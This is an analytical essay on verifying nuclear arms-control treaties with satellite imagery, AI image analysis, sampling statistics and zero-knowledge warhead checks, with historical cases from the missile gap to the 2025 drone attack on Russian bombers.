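Letting crews remove the codes would protect launchers on patrol but weaken the check. If every legal launcher always carried a code, one launcher without a code would prove a violation. When crews can remove the codes, an unmarked launcher on the road may be legal, so inspectors would have to show that more launchers were on the road than were missing from the bases, which is much harder.

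To count warheads, the inspecting country would choose a missile, and the host would uncover its front section and leave the re-entry vehicles exposed until the satellite passed. On some Minuteman missiles, these are about 55 centimeters across at the base, which is about two pixels at a resolution of 30 centimeters and five or six at 10 centimeters. The sharper image would make it much easier to tell apart re-entry vehicles standing close together. If cloud blocked the view, the host would have to uncover the missile again.

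Morić and Korda would remove the covers that were left on re-entry vehicles while inspectors counted them. They argue that a satellite a few hundred kilometers away could not measure the vehicles precisely or work out what they are made of. The US government has also published photographs of its own re-entry vehicles that are much clearer than satellite images.

Storage sites need a different approach, because the warheads would stay inside. The host would report any movement of large vehicles, and radar satellites would look for unreported traffic. Compacted sand on the access roads would record tracks clearly, and small radar reflectors beside the road would reveal movements of a few millimeters. The host could also lay metal chains across the road that a truck would shift but wind would not. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would slow any removal of warheads, since moving the blocks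 would take heavy equipment that satellites can see.

| What the inspecting country checks | What the host does | What AI could do | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Opens a chosen door | Flag loading equipment between checks | About 10 cm to look for a missile; 1.2–2.5 m to see an open door |
| Submarines | Opens hatches in port | Count boats in port | About 10 cm to look into the tubes; 4.5–6 m to recognize a submarine |
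| Bombers | Paints codes on them | Detect, classify and count them | 1.5 m to recognize an aircraft; about 30 cm to read large codes |
| Mobile launchers | Marks them and parks them outside | Count them and compare markings | 60 cm to recognize a type of vehicle; about 30 cm to read large codes |
| Warheads on a missile | Uncovers the front section | Very little, as people can count a few objects | About 10 cm |
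| Storage sites | Puts sand, reflectors or chains on roads | Flag unexpected movement | Radar that can detect shifts of millimeters |

AI matters most for monitoring bombers and storage sites, where software would have to examine a constant stream of radar images. It matters less for the scheduled checks because a human analyst could easily look at one picture of an open silo.

The inspecting country would also need a secure way to say which missile it wanted to see and when. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement, give Washington and Moscow a secure 24-hour channel for treaty notifications (Al-Sayed, 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*).

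### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors do not have to check every missile to deter cheating. Suppose a country puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles. Each random check then has a 90% chance of landing on a legal missile, so the chance that n checks catch at least one violation is:

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of catching this violation is 65% with 10 checks and 85% with 18. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, but only the ten Type One visits counted warheads on missiles, one missile at a time. Some of those visits could go to bomber bases, so inspectors had at most a 65% chance of catching the violation in a year. If the cheating continued for five years, 50 checks would raise the chance to 99.5%.

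A violation of this size would involve 40 of the 400 Minuteman missiles. Loading each with three warheads instead of one would add 80 warheads, about as many as one US submarine carries. Smaller violations are much harder to detect. If only 1% of the missiles carried extra warheads, 50 checks would have about a 40% chance of finding one of them.

More frequent remote checks could compensate for their lower reliability. Morić and Korda expect that countries could agree to more of them because they would disrupt a base less than a visit by inspectors. If each check has a probability d of recognizing a violation that is in view, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.1d)ⁿ. If d is 0.5, 21 remote checks are about as likely to detect a violation as ten perfect ones.

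This works only if the checks fail independently. The table compares a method that misses half of violations at random with one that a cheater may have learned to fool every time.

| How reliable the checks are | 10 checks | 18 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every check recognizes a violation | 65% | 85% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Each check independently has a 50% chance of recognizing one | 40% | 60% | 92% | 99.4% |
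| There is a 50% chance that the cheater can fool every check | 33% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| The cheater can certainly fool every check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For example, a host might find a way to remove the extra warheads after learning which missile the inspectors had chosen but before uncovering it. The same trick could then work at every inspection. Morić and Korda reply that the host would not learn the choice early enough. A treaty would therefore have to keep the notice shorter than the time it takes to remove a warhead, and satellites would have to watch the silo between the notice and the inspection.

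Adding a different kind of check would help more than repeating the same one. Extra warheads have to be brought from storage, so a cheater who could hide them from the camera above the silo might still leave evidence on the road from the storage site.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a remote check wrongly reported an extra warhead 2% of the time, 50 checks a year would produce one false alarm a year on average. Inspectors at a base can walk around a suspicious object and ask the host about it, but an analyst looking at a satellite image would have to ask for another viewing, which the host might see as harassment.

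### What satellites would miss

The most obvious objection is that a satellite cannot tell a warhead from a decoy. Morić and Korda accept this but argue that counting re-entry vehicles still sets an upper limit, because a missile cannot carry more warheads than it has re-entry vehicles. A country would gain little by passing off decoys as warheads, since the decoys would count toward its own limit. This is a good answer for a treaty that limits deployed warheads, but it would not work for one on dismantling them, because a country could destroy decoys and keep the real warheads.

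Warheads in storage and on short-range weapons are harder to monitor. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic nuclear weapons, and the United States has about 200. New START did not cover these weapons, and its inspectors could not enter warhead storage sites. The Federation of American Scientists says a treaty on all warheads would involve many more sites, and that inspecting them would be expensive for one side and disruptive for the other. This makes a strong case for remote monitoring, even though satellites are less able to monitor these warheads.

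Satellites would probably miss the movement of a few weapons, but Morić and Korda argue that a hidden stockpile large enough to matter militarily would need fences, bunkers and guards for years. They add that commercial images have already revealed work on storage sites in Belarus and the United States. However, we can't tell from these discoveries how many sites analysts have missed.

Morić and Korda's plan for storage sites also starts with some inspectors. Before monitoring switched to satellites, they would visit sites that the host country had declared free of nuclear weapons and confirm that none were there. Morić and Korda think these visits would be easier to accept because the inspectors would not go near a weapon. Russia would still have to allow inspections, which it has refused to do since 2022.

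Cooperation is the hardest part. Russia stopped sending even data and notifications in 2023, and the new proposal would require those and much more. Morić and Korda reply that the agreement could be informal, which would avoid a ratification vote in the US Senate, and that a government's refusal to uncover a missile would itself be a warning. They also note that the United States could still rule out a large Russian violation after the data stopped, though this gives less assurance about extra warheads on existing missiles.

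Remote monitoring should at least be easier for states to accept than on-site inspections. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state wants to prove that it is complying without revealing anything else. An inspector examining a battleship may see other things at the naval base, or carry away revealing dust on their shoes. A satellite can observe only what is in the open, and the host can decide what to leave in view, though an adversary might still use the images to plan an attack.

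Russia may also have less to gain from data exchanges. Morić and Korda write that the United States publishes much more about its nuclear forces than Russia does, which makes the exchanges especially valuable to the United States. Russia might therefore want something in return, such as limits on missile defense.

### Confirming that an object is a warhead

A treaty that limited every warhead would need a way to confirm that a sealed container held a warhead. Radiation measurements could do this, but they could also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The detector has to be close by, because the atmosphere absorbs the radiation long before it could reach a satellite.

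One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes detailed measurements but displays only yes or no. A neural network trained on radiation readings from real warheads could decide which answer to display. But someone who examined the network might be able to recover some of those readings, so the host would not want inspectors to study it closely. The inspectors would then have to worry that the host had rigged it.

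A zero-knowledge method avoids this problem because nobody records the secret measurement. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one in 2014. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a person can prove that a statement is true without revealing why.

One method of checking a warhead sends a beam of neutrons through the object, and a grid of detectors counts the neutrons on the other side. Suppose both countries agree that every detector should finish at 1,000. The host knows that a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a particular detector, so it secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, and does the same for the others. If the object is a real warhead, every detector finishes at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about what is inside. If the object is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through to that detector, the count finishes at about 1,100,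 and the mismatch reveals the fake.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a warhead they already trust, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which warhead. A host that submits a fake has a 50% chance of going undetected in one round and about a 3% chance of going undetected in all of five rounds.

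In 2016, Sébastien Philippe led an experiment that tested a way to check whether nuclear warheads match without revealing their design. The experiment used patterns of steel and aluminum cubes instead of warheads, and the method worked without AI. Using it under a treaty would require inspectors and equipment beside the weapons, so it could not replace visits to nuclear sites.

Recent research has looked at detecting weapons in orbit, where no atmosphere gets in the way. In July, MIT News' *New satellite system could detect nukes in space* reported that Areg Danagoulian had proposed a satellite sensor that could check a suspicious spacecraft with 99% accuracy. That would be impressive for a single satellite, but if the remaining 1% were false alarms, checking all 7,852 working satellites in the Starlink internet network would wrongly implicate nearly 80 of them.

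Patrick Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, simulated how to inspect a satellite network the size of Starlink. In his design, described in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026), an inspecting spacecraft fires high-energy photons at a satellite and looks for the neutrons that a warhead would release. Checking all of Starlink in five years, with a 90% chance of detecting any single warhead, would take 69 spacecraft flying alongside the satellites. Checking a random tenth of the network would take only 17.

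In the smaller search, sampling and imperfect detection sharply reduce the chance of success. If five satellites carried warheads, each would have a 10% chance of being sampled and a 90% chance of being detected if it was, or a 9% chance of detection overall. The chance of finding at least one of the five would be just over 37%. The method still needs a powerful laser that can operate in space, and the satellites' owner would have to allow the close approaches.

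### How the IAEA uses satellites and AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images, software and inspectors together to search for secret nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the agency receives tips from national intelligence services and compares them with its own information. When a site looks suspicious, the agency investigates it.

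Scott Stewart, a data scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that the agency is especially interested in machine learning because, with thousands of nuclear facilities in the world, it often has too much data to examine by hand.

In 2022 two IAEA employees presented a system that uses deep learning to detect changes in buildings and other infrastructure. Larson and Laffite (2022) explain in *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* that most of the recent building detectors had focused on cities, whereas nuclear sites have buildings of many unusual sizes and types. In another study, *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets*, the software found most of the structures the researchers were looking for but also produced some false alarms. The researchers expected it to save analysts substantial work.

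These systems find buildings, which is much easier than working out what happens inside them. The IAEA can send inspectors to check, at least in countries that have accepted broad inspection rights, so its experience is better evidence that AI can help direct inspectors than that AI can replace them. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) likewise discuss remote monitoring as a way to reduce the need for on-site inspections.

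### Could rivals trust the same software?

Morić and Korda's proposal does not strictly require shared software. Each country could analyze satellite images with its own software, keep the method secret and raise any problem with the other side. The two countries would run into difficulty if one's software detected a violation and the other denied it.

Commercial images would help because a government could show them to its rival and the public without revealing what its spy satellites can do. However, *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) warns that AI can produce images that may be indistinguishable from real ones, so verification needs reliable ways to authenticate data. A satellite company could digitally sign each image so that both countries could detect later changes, but they would still have to trust the company and the satellite.

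The same technology could let rivals test software on shared images without giving each other pictures of real bases. In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues build imaginary sites with video game software and use AI to make the pictures look realistic. They can change the season, the resolution and the time between satellite passes, and simulate a country complying or cheating.

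A useful test would need several hundred images. If software finds every violation in 300 independent tests, testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those in the test. A rival could still devise a kind of violation that the test did not include, so each country should contribute its own secret test cases. Countries should also contribute real images, because software that does well on artificial pictures may do worse on snow, mud and unfamiliar camouflage.

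The two governments could begin this work before they are ready to negotiate. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws lessons from nuclear verification for limits on AI. One is to do the technical preparation even when a political opportunity seems unlikely.

Training data is another possible source of mistrust. Al-Sayed, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, studies how biased data could affect software's interpretation of images of nuclear forces. Software trained mostly on Russian launchers, for example, might be better at spotting Russian violations than American ones. A country could also deliberately add misleading examples that train the software to ignore vehicles with a particular marking.

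Both countries would want to inspect the training data and keep identical copies of the finished program. They could compare digital fingerprints of the copies before each use, which would reveal any later change but not a flaw present from the start. Knowing more about the software would help a country trust it, but would also make it easier for that country to practice fooling it.

Alerts would be more useful if the software explained them. The other side can't answer an alert that contains only "violation: 97%", but both sides can check one that marks a vehicle, compares its length and axles with those of a known launcher, and shows when it arrived. The explanation may still not reflect how the network reached its result, so analysts should be able to reach the same conclusion from the image itself.

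People would have to make the final judgment. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the US think tank SCSP, reports that US intelligence and defense agencies still rely mostly on people to analyze images, even though the software is mature. SCSP recommends that machines make the first detection and people remain responsible for judging it. SCSP is mainly concerned with military advantage, but this division of labor also suits a treaty, because a false accusation could do serious damage.

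New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission where the two countries could discuss technical problems and settle disputes, and Morić and Korda want a similar body for the agreement they propose. If software reported an extra warhead, officials could meet there, compare the original images and ask the host to uncover the missile again.

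## When does evidence of compliance become targeting information?

Evidence that a state is complying with a treaty helps an attacker if it shows where weapons are and stays correct until the attack arrives. Careful treaty rules can prevent this for mobile launchers, but they do much less for silos and parked bombers, which stay where the monitor counted them. A state with a small arsenal also risks more with each disclosure.

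### A deal needs enough monitoring, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states pay for arms races when an agreement to stop would leave them better off. They argue that such agreements are difficult because inspectors with enough access to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere.

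In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. The first state can pay a cost k to try to build new weapons, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor catches the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the way the model discounts future gains, the first state can be persuaded to comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is the total benefit of the deal, which comes from avoiding an arms race or a war. The monitor can offer up to S as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the first state would be with the new weapons than if the monitor caught and punished it. The left side is the reward that state should expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it should expect to gain.

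For example, suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 50. The monitor then needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching a failed attempt. If the new weapons would be more valuable, so that G is 80, the monitor needs at least a two-in-three chance.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also define a maximum level of access, the security requirement, beyond which the monitor would gain more by using what it had learned to attack or outbuild the other state than by keeping the deal. A treaty with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If satellites and spies already provide enough monitoring, the two states can reach a deal without inspections.

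The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The states could increase monitoring until neither would gain from cheating.

### The evidence from past arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty thought ships could be counted without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree.

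Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain did not want them to see how small its stocks of war material had become. British officials worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

A 1964 proposal to freeze the number of US and Soviet missiles failed, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without inspections.

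The INF Treaty needed inspections because it banned missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its weapons factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one production site in each country. At the Soviet site, American inspectors used a scanner that could tell a banned missile from a similar legal one without revealing the legal missile's design.

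The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, while senior US officials thought he was hiding weapons.

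These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which makes them important cases. The figure doesn't measure how much of that spending resulted from fear of inspections.

### How much does politics explain?

One objection is that governments have to want a deal before they argue about how to verify it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point and doubts that the two sides are seriously open to an agreement today.

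The INF Treaty fits this objection and the theory equally well. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders' judgment of the risk had changed, perhaps because Gorbachev already wanted an agreement. If the danger of inspections depends so heavily on what leaders believe, it is hard to measure separately from their willingness to make a deal.

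New START raises the same problem. Russia accepted inspections for nine years and then refused to resume them in 2022, even though the procedures had not changed. Coe and Vaynman could reply that the information had become more dangerous because the United States was now arming a country at war with Russia. Both explanations are plausible.

Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics matters, but argue that skeptics at home would be easier to satisfy if states could safely allow more inspections. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role. It argues that uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

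### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than from a technical calculation. Moscow also saw compulsory inspections as an opportunity for espionage. The two sides disagreed about procedures and wording too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Both countries continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

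Suppose seismometers detected 100 unexplained events a year, and ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose events at random, three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. If better seismometers could identify 70 of the events as earthquakes, leaving only 30 unexplained, three inspections would have a 72% chance. Better remote sensing would therefore have helped more than four extra inspections would have.

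### AI changes both limits

If software can count launchers and flag unusual activity in satellite images, a missile treaty could require less access. But AI can also extract more information from whatever access the host allows.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman's 2021 article applying the theory to new technology, explains why this second effect is hard to control. The host needs to know what the monitor can learn, a condition Vaynman calls demonstrable control. Two states can agree on where a camera points and how sharp its pictures are, but the monitor will find it much harder to prove what it can infer with its software, because showing the software to a rival might reveal military secrets.

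For example, inspectors might photograph launchers at a base to prove how many there are. The photographs might also show mud on the tires, and software could compare the mud with soil maps and years of satellite images to suggest where the launchers had been. The host can't take the photographs back, and a better AI model might reveal more from them five years later.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* concludes that AI will make agreements less likely overall but should help with treaties that need no inspections. Its description of AI as unreliable is now partly out of date, but the concern about secrecy still applies. Daley describes a similar problem in verifying limits on AI training, where better analysis makes it easier both to detect violations and to infer the other side's secrets.

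The table uses invented numbers to show how these effects could combine.

| Situation | Chance of detecting cheating without access | Chance needed for a deal | Highest chance the host can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 60% | 70% | Deal with inspections |
| AI improves remote monitoring | 65% | 60% | 70% | Deal without inspections |
| AI extracts more from inspections | 40% | 60% | 50% | No deal |
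| AI does both, with a modest gain in remote monitoring | 55% | 60% | 50% | No deal |
| AI does both, with a large gain in remote monitoring | 65% | 60% | 50% | Deal without inspections |

In the fourth row, AI makes inspections too dangerous before it can replace them. The net effect therefore depends largely on whether remote monitoring can verify the treaty without inspections, which is easier for silos and bombers than for warheads.

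Negotiators can respond by limiting only what satellites can count, as they did in SALT I. They could also build the monitoring software together, as Vaynman suggests, so that both sides understand what it can do.

But the chance of detection needed for a deal may not stay at 60%, because smaller violations matter more when nuclear forces are easier to destroy.

### How to count weapons without exposing them

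A treaty monitor can wait days for information that an attacker would need within the hour. Negotiators can therefore provide information that is good enough for counting but too old or too general for targeting.

START I let each side count the other's road-mobile missile launchers while leaving them room to hide. The treaty required each side to base these launchers in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each, where the other side could count them. From there the launchers could move around a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, which is up to 25,000 times larger.

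The treaty also let each side ask the other up to seven times a year to display launchers or bombers in the open. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. A request for road-mobile launchers could cover no more than a tenth of the force, all at one base. In a crisis, either side could disperse its forces and suspend both displays and inspections.

Showing one base at a time protects the host, but it also lets the host move illegal launchers away from a base before displaying it. The monitor therefore needs to watch the roads after making its request.

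Delayed data can also help an attacker, because old positions can reveal habits. Suppose launcher crews have 50 shelters but spend 80% of their nights in ten favorites. Striking ten shelters at random would destroy 20% of the launchers on average, but an attacker who had learned the favorites from a year of old position reports would destroy an average of 80%. AI makes such patterns easier to find, so reporting totals is safer than reporting old positions.

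Totals still need to be checked. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed that a state hand over a complete list of its weapons with every entry encrypted. Inspectors would choose a few entries, and the state would provide only those keys. The state could not secretly rewrite the list afterward, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the unopened entries.

| Design feature | Information for the monitor | Protection for the host | Main weakness |
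|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed data | Past numbers and positions | Launchers have moved since | Can reveal habits |
| Totals instead of positions | Size of the force | Gives no locations | Needs spot checks |
| Exposure at base but not on patrol | Number of launchers at one base | Launchers can leave afterward | Does not protect launchers that stay at base |
| Chosen time windows | Number visible for a few hours | Host knows when its forces are exposed | Other countries' satellites may also be watching |
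| Markings removed before dispersal | Each launcher's home base | Markings cannot identify launchers on the road | Legal and illegal launchers look alike |

Morić and Korda's plan for remote verification uses several of these features. Most of them do little to protect silos, because silos don't move.

### Why a small arsenal has more to lose

Suppose a treaty reveals the positions of ten mobile launchers, raising an attacker's chance of destroying each of those ten from 50% to 90%. The expected number of surviving launchers falls from 100 to 96 in a force of 200, but from 10 to 6 in a force of 20.

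A small arsenal may also need closer monitoring, because a few extra weapons can change the balance more when the limit is low. Coe and Vaynman observe, for example, that limiting a technically advanced state to 100 nuclear weapons would take less monitoring than limiting it to none. A small nuclear power may therefore have to reveal more than a large one, even though disclosure is more dangerous for it.

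China has long relied on secrecy for this reason. It can no longer hide its silos, but it can hide which ones contain missiles. Suppose 100 of the 320 silos discovered in 2021 are loaded. An attacker that did not know which would need 640 warheads to aim two at every silo. If China opened every silo to prove how many missiles it had, the attacker would need only 200.

China could instead open 32 silos that the monitor picked at random. If ten contained missiles, the monitor could estimate only that China had loaded about 50 to 150 of its 320 silos, but that would be enough to rule out a claim that all were full. An attacker could then ignore the 22 silos it had seen empty, but it would still need 596 warheads to cover the other 298. China might also load some of the empty silos later.

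Disclosure should become less dangerous for China as its arsenal grows, because each launcher or silo it reveals will be a smaller share of the force, though Beijing may still not want to disclose more.

### Can states live with being watched?

Morić has argued that evidence of compliance can become targeting information, most fully in the 2023 article *Nuclear Stability in a World with Overhead Transparency*. Slides from Princeton University, based partly on that article, begin with what happens when states know too little. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union helped create American fears of a "bomber gap" by flying the same aircraft past twice at an air show. By June 1964, American satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet intercontinental missile complexes. Four years later, US intelligence could state that the Soviet Union had built no new complexes in the past year.

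Morić does not think that satellites caused arms control. Political relations had to improve first, and the satellites then made verification possible.

The slides describe the limits of satellite imagery as "a feature and not a bug". A satellite can show enough to discourage worst-case guesses but not enough to make an attacker certain of success. Morić expects that constant observation, combined with years of data and AI, may soon let states locate mobile launchers. But an attacker would still have to destroy them all at once, along with the silos, submarines, bombers and command posts. The slides conclude that the United States does not have enough weapons to do this.

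Morić argues that governments should accept that they are visible and agree on norms to keep their visibility from causing an arms build-up. In a later summary, *Advances in Earth Observation Capabilities and their Impact on Nuclear Stability*, Morić (2024) warned that greater visibility could instead start a destabilizing arms race.

The argument is strongest for Russia, which has a large and varied force, and weaker for a country with a few launchers. It also assumes that even a small chance of retaliation will deter leaders, an assumption most nuclear-armed states have not relied on when planning their own forces.

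### When everyone can buy the pictures

Commercial satellites have made much of this visibility available to anyone. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (Morić, 2022) covered 300 optical and radar systems operating in September 2021. According to the Princeton slides, commercial radar satellites could observe an average place in the Northern Hemisphere at least every two hours, and optical ones at least every six. These figures are for a resolution of 5 meters, which is enough to watch a base but not to identify most vehicles.

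Vaynman points out that a state gives up little by letting inspectors visit a base that anyone can already see. Public images can also help calm a crisis. Withorne, in *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, suggests using accessible information to "fact check" nuclear threats. If a leader announced a nuclear alert but commercial images showed no unusual activity at the bases, other governments might react more cautiously, though the images could not rule out preparations under a roof.

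Wider access also makes it harder to control who sees what a treaty requires a country to reveal. If Russia opened a silo for an American satellite, a Chinese or commercial satellite might photograph it too. Moscow would have to consider everyone who could use the picture, including countries outside the treaty.

Public images can also make disputes harder to settle. Morić warns that they increase public pressure and leave governments less room for face-saving compromises. A government that might have quietly corrected a small violation could find it harder to back down once the pictures have appeared on the news.

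### The attack on Russia's bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Some of the aircraft hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

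New START did not force Russia to leave its bombers in the open, contrary to a claim that spread after the attack. Article X of the treaty banned concealment that would impede verification by satellite, but it specifically allowed environmental shelters for strategic weapons. Russia had also suspended its participation more than two years before the attack. START I, which expired in 2009, did require bombers to be displayed outside, but only for a few hours after a request.

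Russia probably left the bombers outside because they are very large and shelters for them are expensive. The United States also parks many of its bombers in the open.

The locations of the bases were public and commercial images showed bombers parked there, so Ukraine did not need treaty data to find the aircraft. A parked bomber may stay in place for days, so a picture taken to count it can also help someone attack it. A similar picture of a mobile launcher would probably be useless by the time a truck full of drones arrived.

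If Ukrainian accounts are right, AI mainly helped the drones reach and hit aircraft that Ukraine already knew how to find. The SBU says people flew the drones remotely, and AI took over on a planned route if a drone lost its signal. Ukrainian accounts also say developers trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum to recognize weak points. Public evidence does not establish how many drones relied on AI or whether it made them more accurate.

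The attack could still make verification harder. Ukraine's targets included Dyagilevo, the base where software had counted aircraft in radar images from 2020. Russia now has a good reason to put its bombers under roofs or move them more often, and either would make them harder to count from space. Like START I, a new treaty could allow shelters but require crews to roll the bombers out for a few hours on request, one base at a time.

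## How do states react when they believe their forces can be found?

States that believe a rival can find their nuclear weapons usually hide them better, build more of them or prepare to fire them sooner. Better hiding can make deterrence more stable, but preparing to fire sooner leaves less time to catch a mistake. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which drew on three workshops at the RAND Corporation, argues that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilizing, and that a nearly working system might be even more dangerous than a working one.

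### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief, boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

CORONA satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) credits the satellite images with ending the debate over whether the Soviet Union led in missiles.

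The images calmed fears in Washington but also exposed Soviet weakness. Long and Green report that Kennedy ordered officials to draft a plan for a first strike because the photographs showed that the Soviets "haven't got an operational missile force". The RAND analyst Andrew Marshall had already noted in 1960 that Soviet crews needed six to eight hours just to load their bombers.

In October 1961, US deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that the US forces left after a surprise attack would be at least as large as the force the Soviets could attack with. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and the following spring he decided to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States.

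Some historians see Khrushchev's decision to place missiles in Cuba as a quick way to make up for the weakness that satellites had exposed. But he had other motives, since the United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was placing its own missiles in Turkey. Historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered. If exposure was part of the reason, the satellite photographs that reassured Washington also helped cause the Cuban Missile Crisis.

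### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

For decades, most outside experts assumed that missile submarines and mobile launchers were nearly impossible to target. Long and Green use declassified histories and officials' accounts to argue that the United States was much better at finding them than these experts knew.

Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail into the Atlantic to bring the United States within range. On the way, they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy listened with a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS. The network used a deep layer of the ocean that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles.

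SOSUS gave only a rough position, so aircraft and quiet attack submarines moved in to find the boat. An attack submarine sometimes followed its target for an entire patrol. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with their targets at least three times in 1970 alone.

In the 1970s, the Soviet navy introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The submarines no longer had to pass American sensors, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. These waters were also too shallow for sound to travel as far as it did in the deep Atlantic.

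The US Navy adapted too, building ships that towed long sonar arrays, developing sensor networks that it could lay quickly, and sending submarines to wait outside Soviet ports. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had been confident that the United States could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarine force at short notice.

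### The search for mobile missiles

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, in 1985. That July, President Ronald Reagan ordered an urgent program to make such missiles vulnerable. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of the force. Even at 75%, a quarter of the launchers would have survived, so success would have limited the damage from retaliation without preventing it.

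Long and Green think intercepted radio signals offered one of the best ways to find the launchers. Each launcher traveled with command, fuel and security vehicles, and its crew probably reported to headquarters from time to time. If a crew gave the code name of the site it had reached, analysts who knew where that site was could locate the launcher.

The evidence that this worked is thin. Two pages of the NSA history cover the subject, but censors blacked them out. Long and Green also cite a Russian officer, but he was relying on Western press reports. A stealth drone that would have watched the launchers continuously never entered service.

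Skeptics point to the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles with no confirmed kills. Long and Green reply that the United States had hardly studied the Iraqi force before the war, that Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers instead of radio, and that conventional bombing requires a much more exact location than a nuclear strike does. These are good reasons not to generalize from Iraq, but the crews' use of landlines also shows that a simple precaution can defeat sophisticated surveillance.

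### Why did no war follow?

One reason is that the United States could never be sure of destroying all of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. The Soviet Union built more missile silos in the 1960s and hardened them, and its crews, who had once needed hours to prepare a launch, became able to fire within minutes in a crisis. Long and Green take no position on whether a US first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

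Soviet leaders may also have stayed calm because they did not know how exposed their submarines were. If so, their calm during the years when the United States tracked those submarines most successfully is weak evidence of how a government behaves when it knows its rival can find its weapons.

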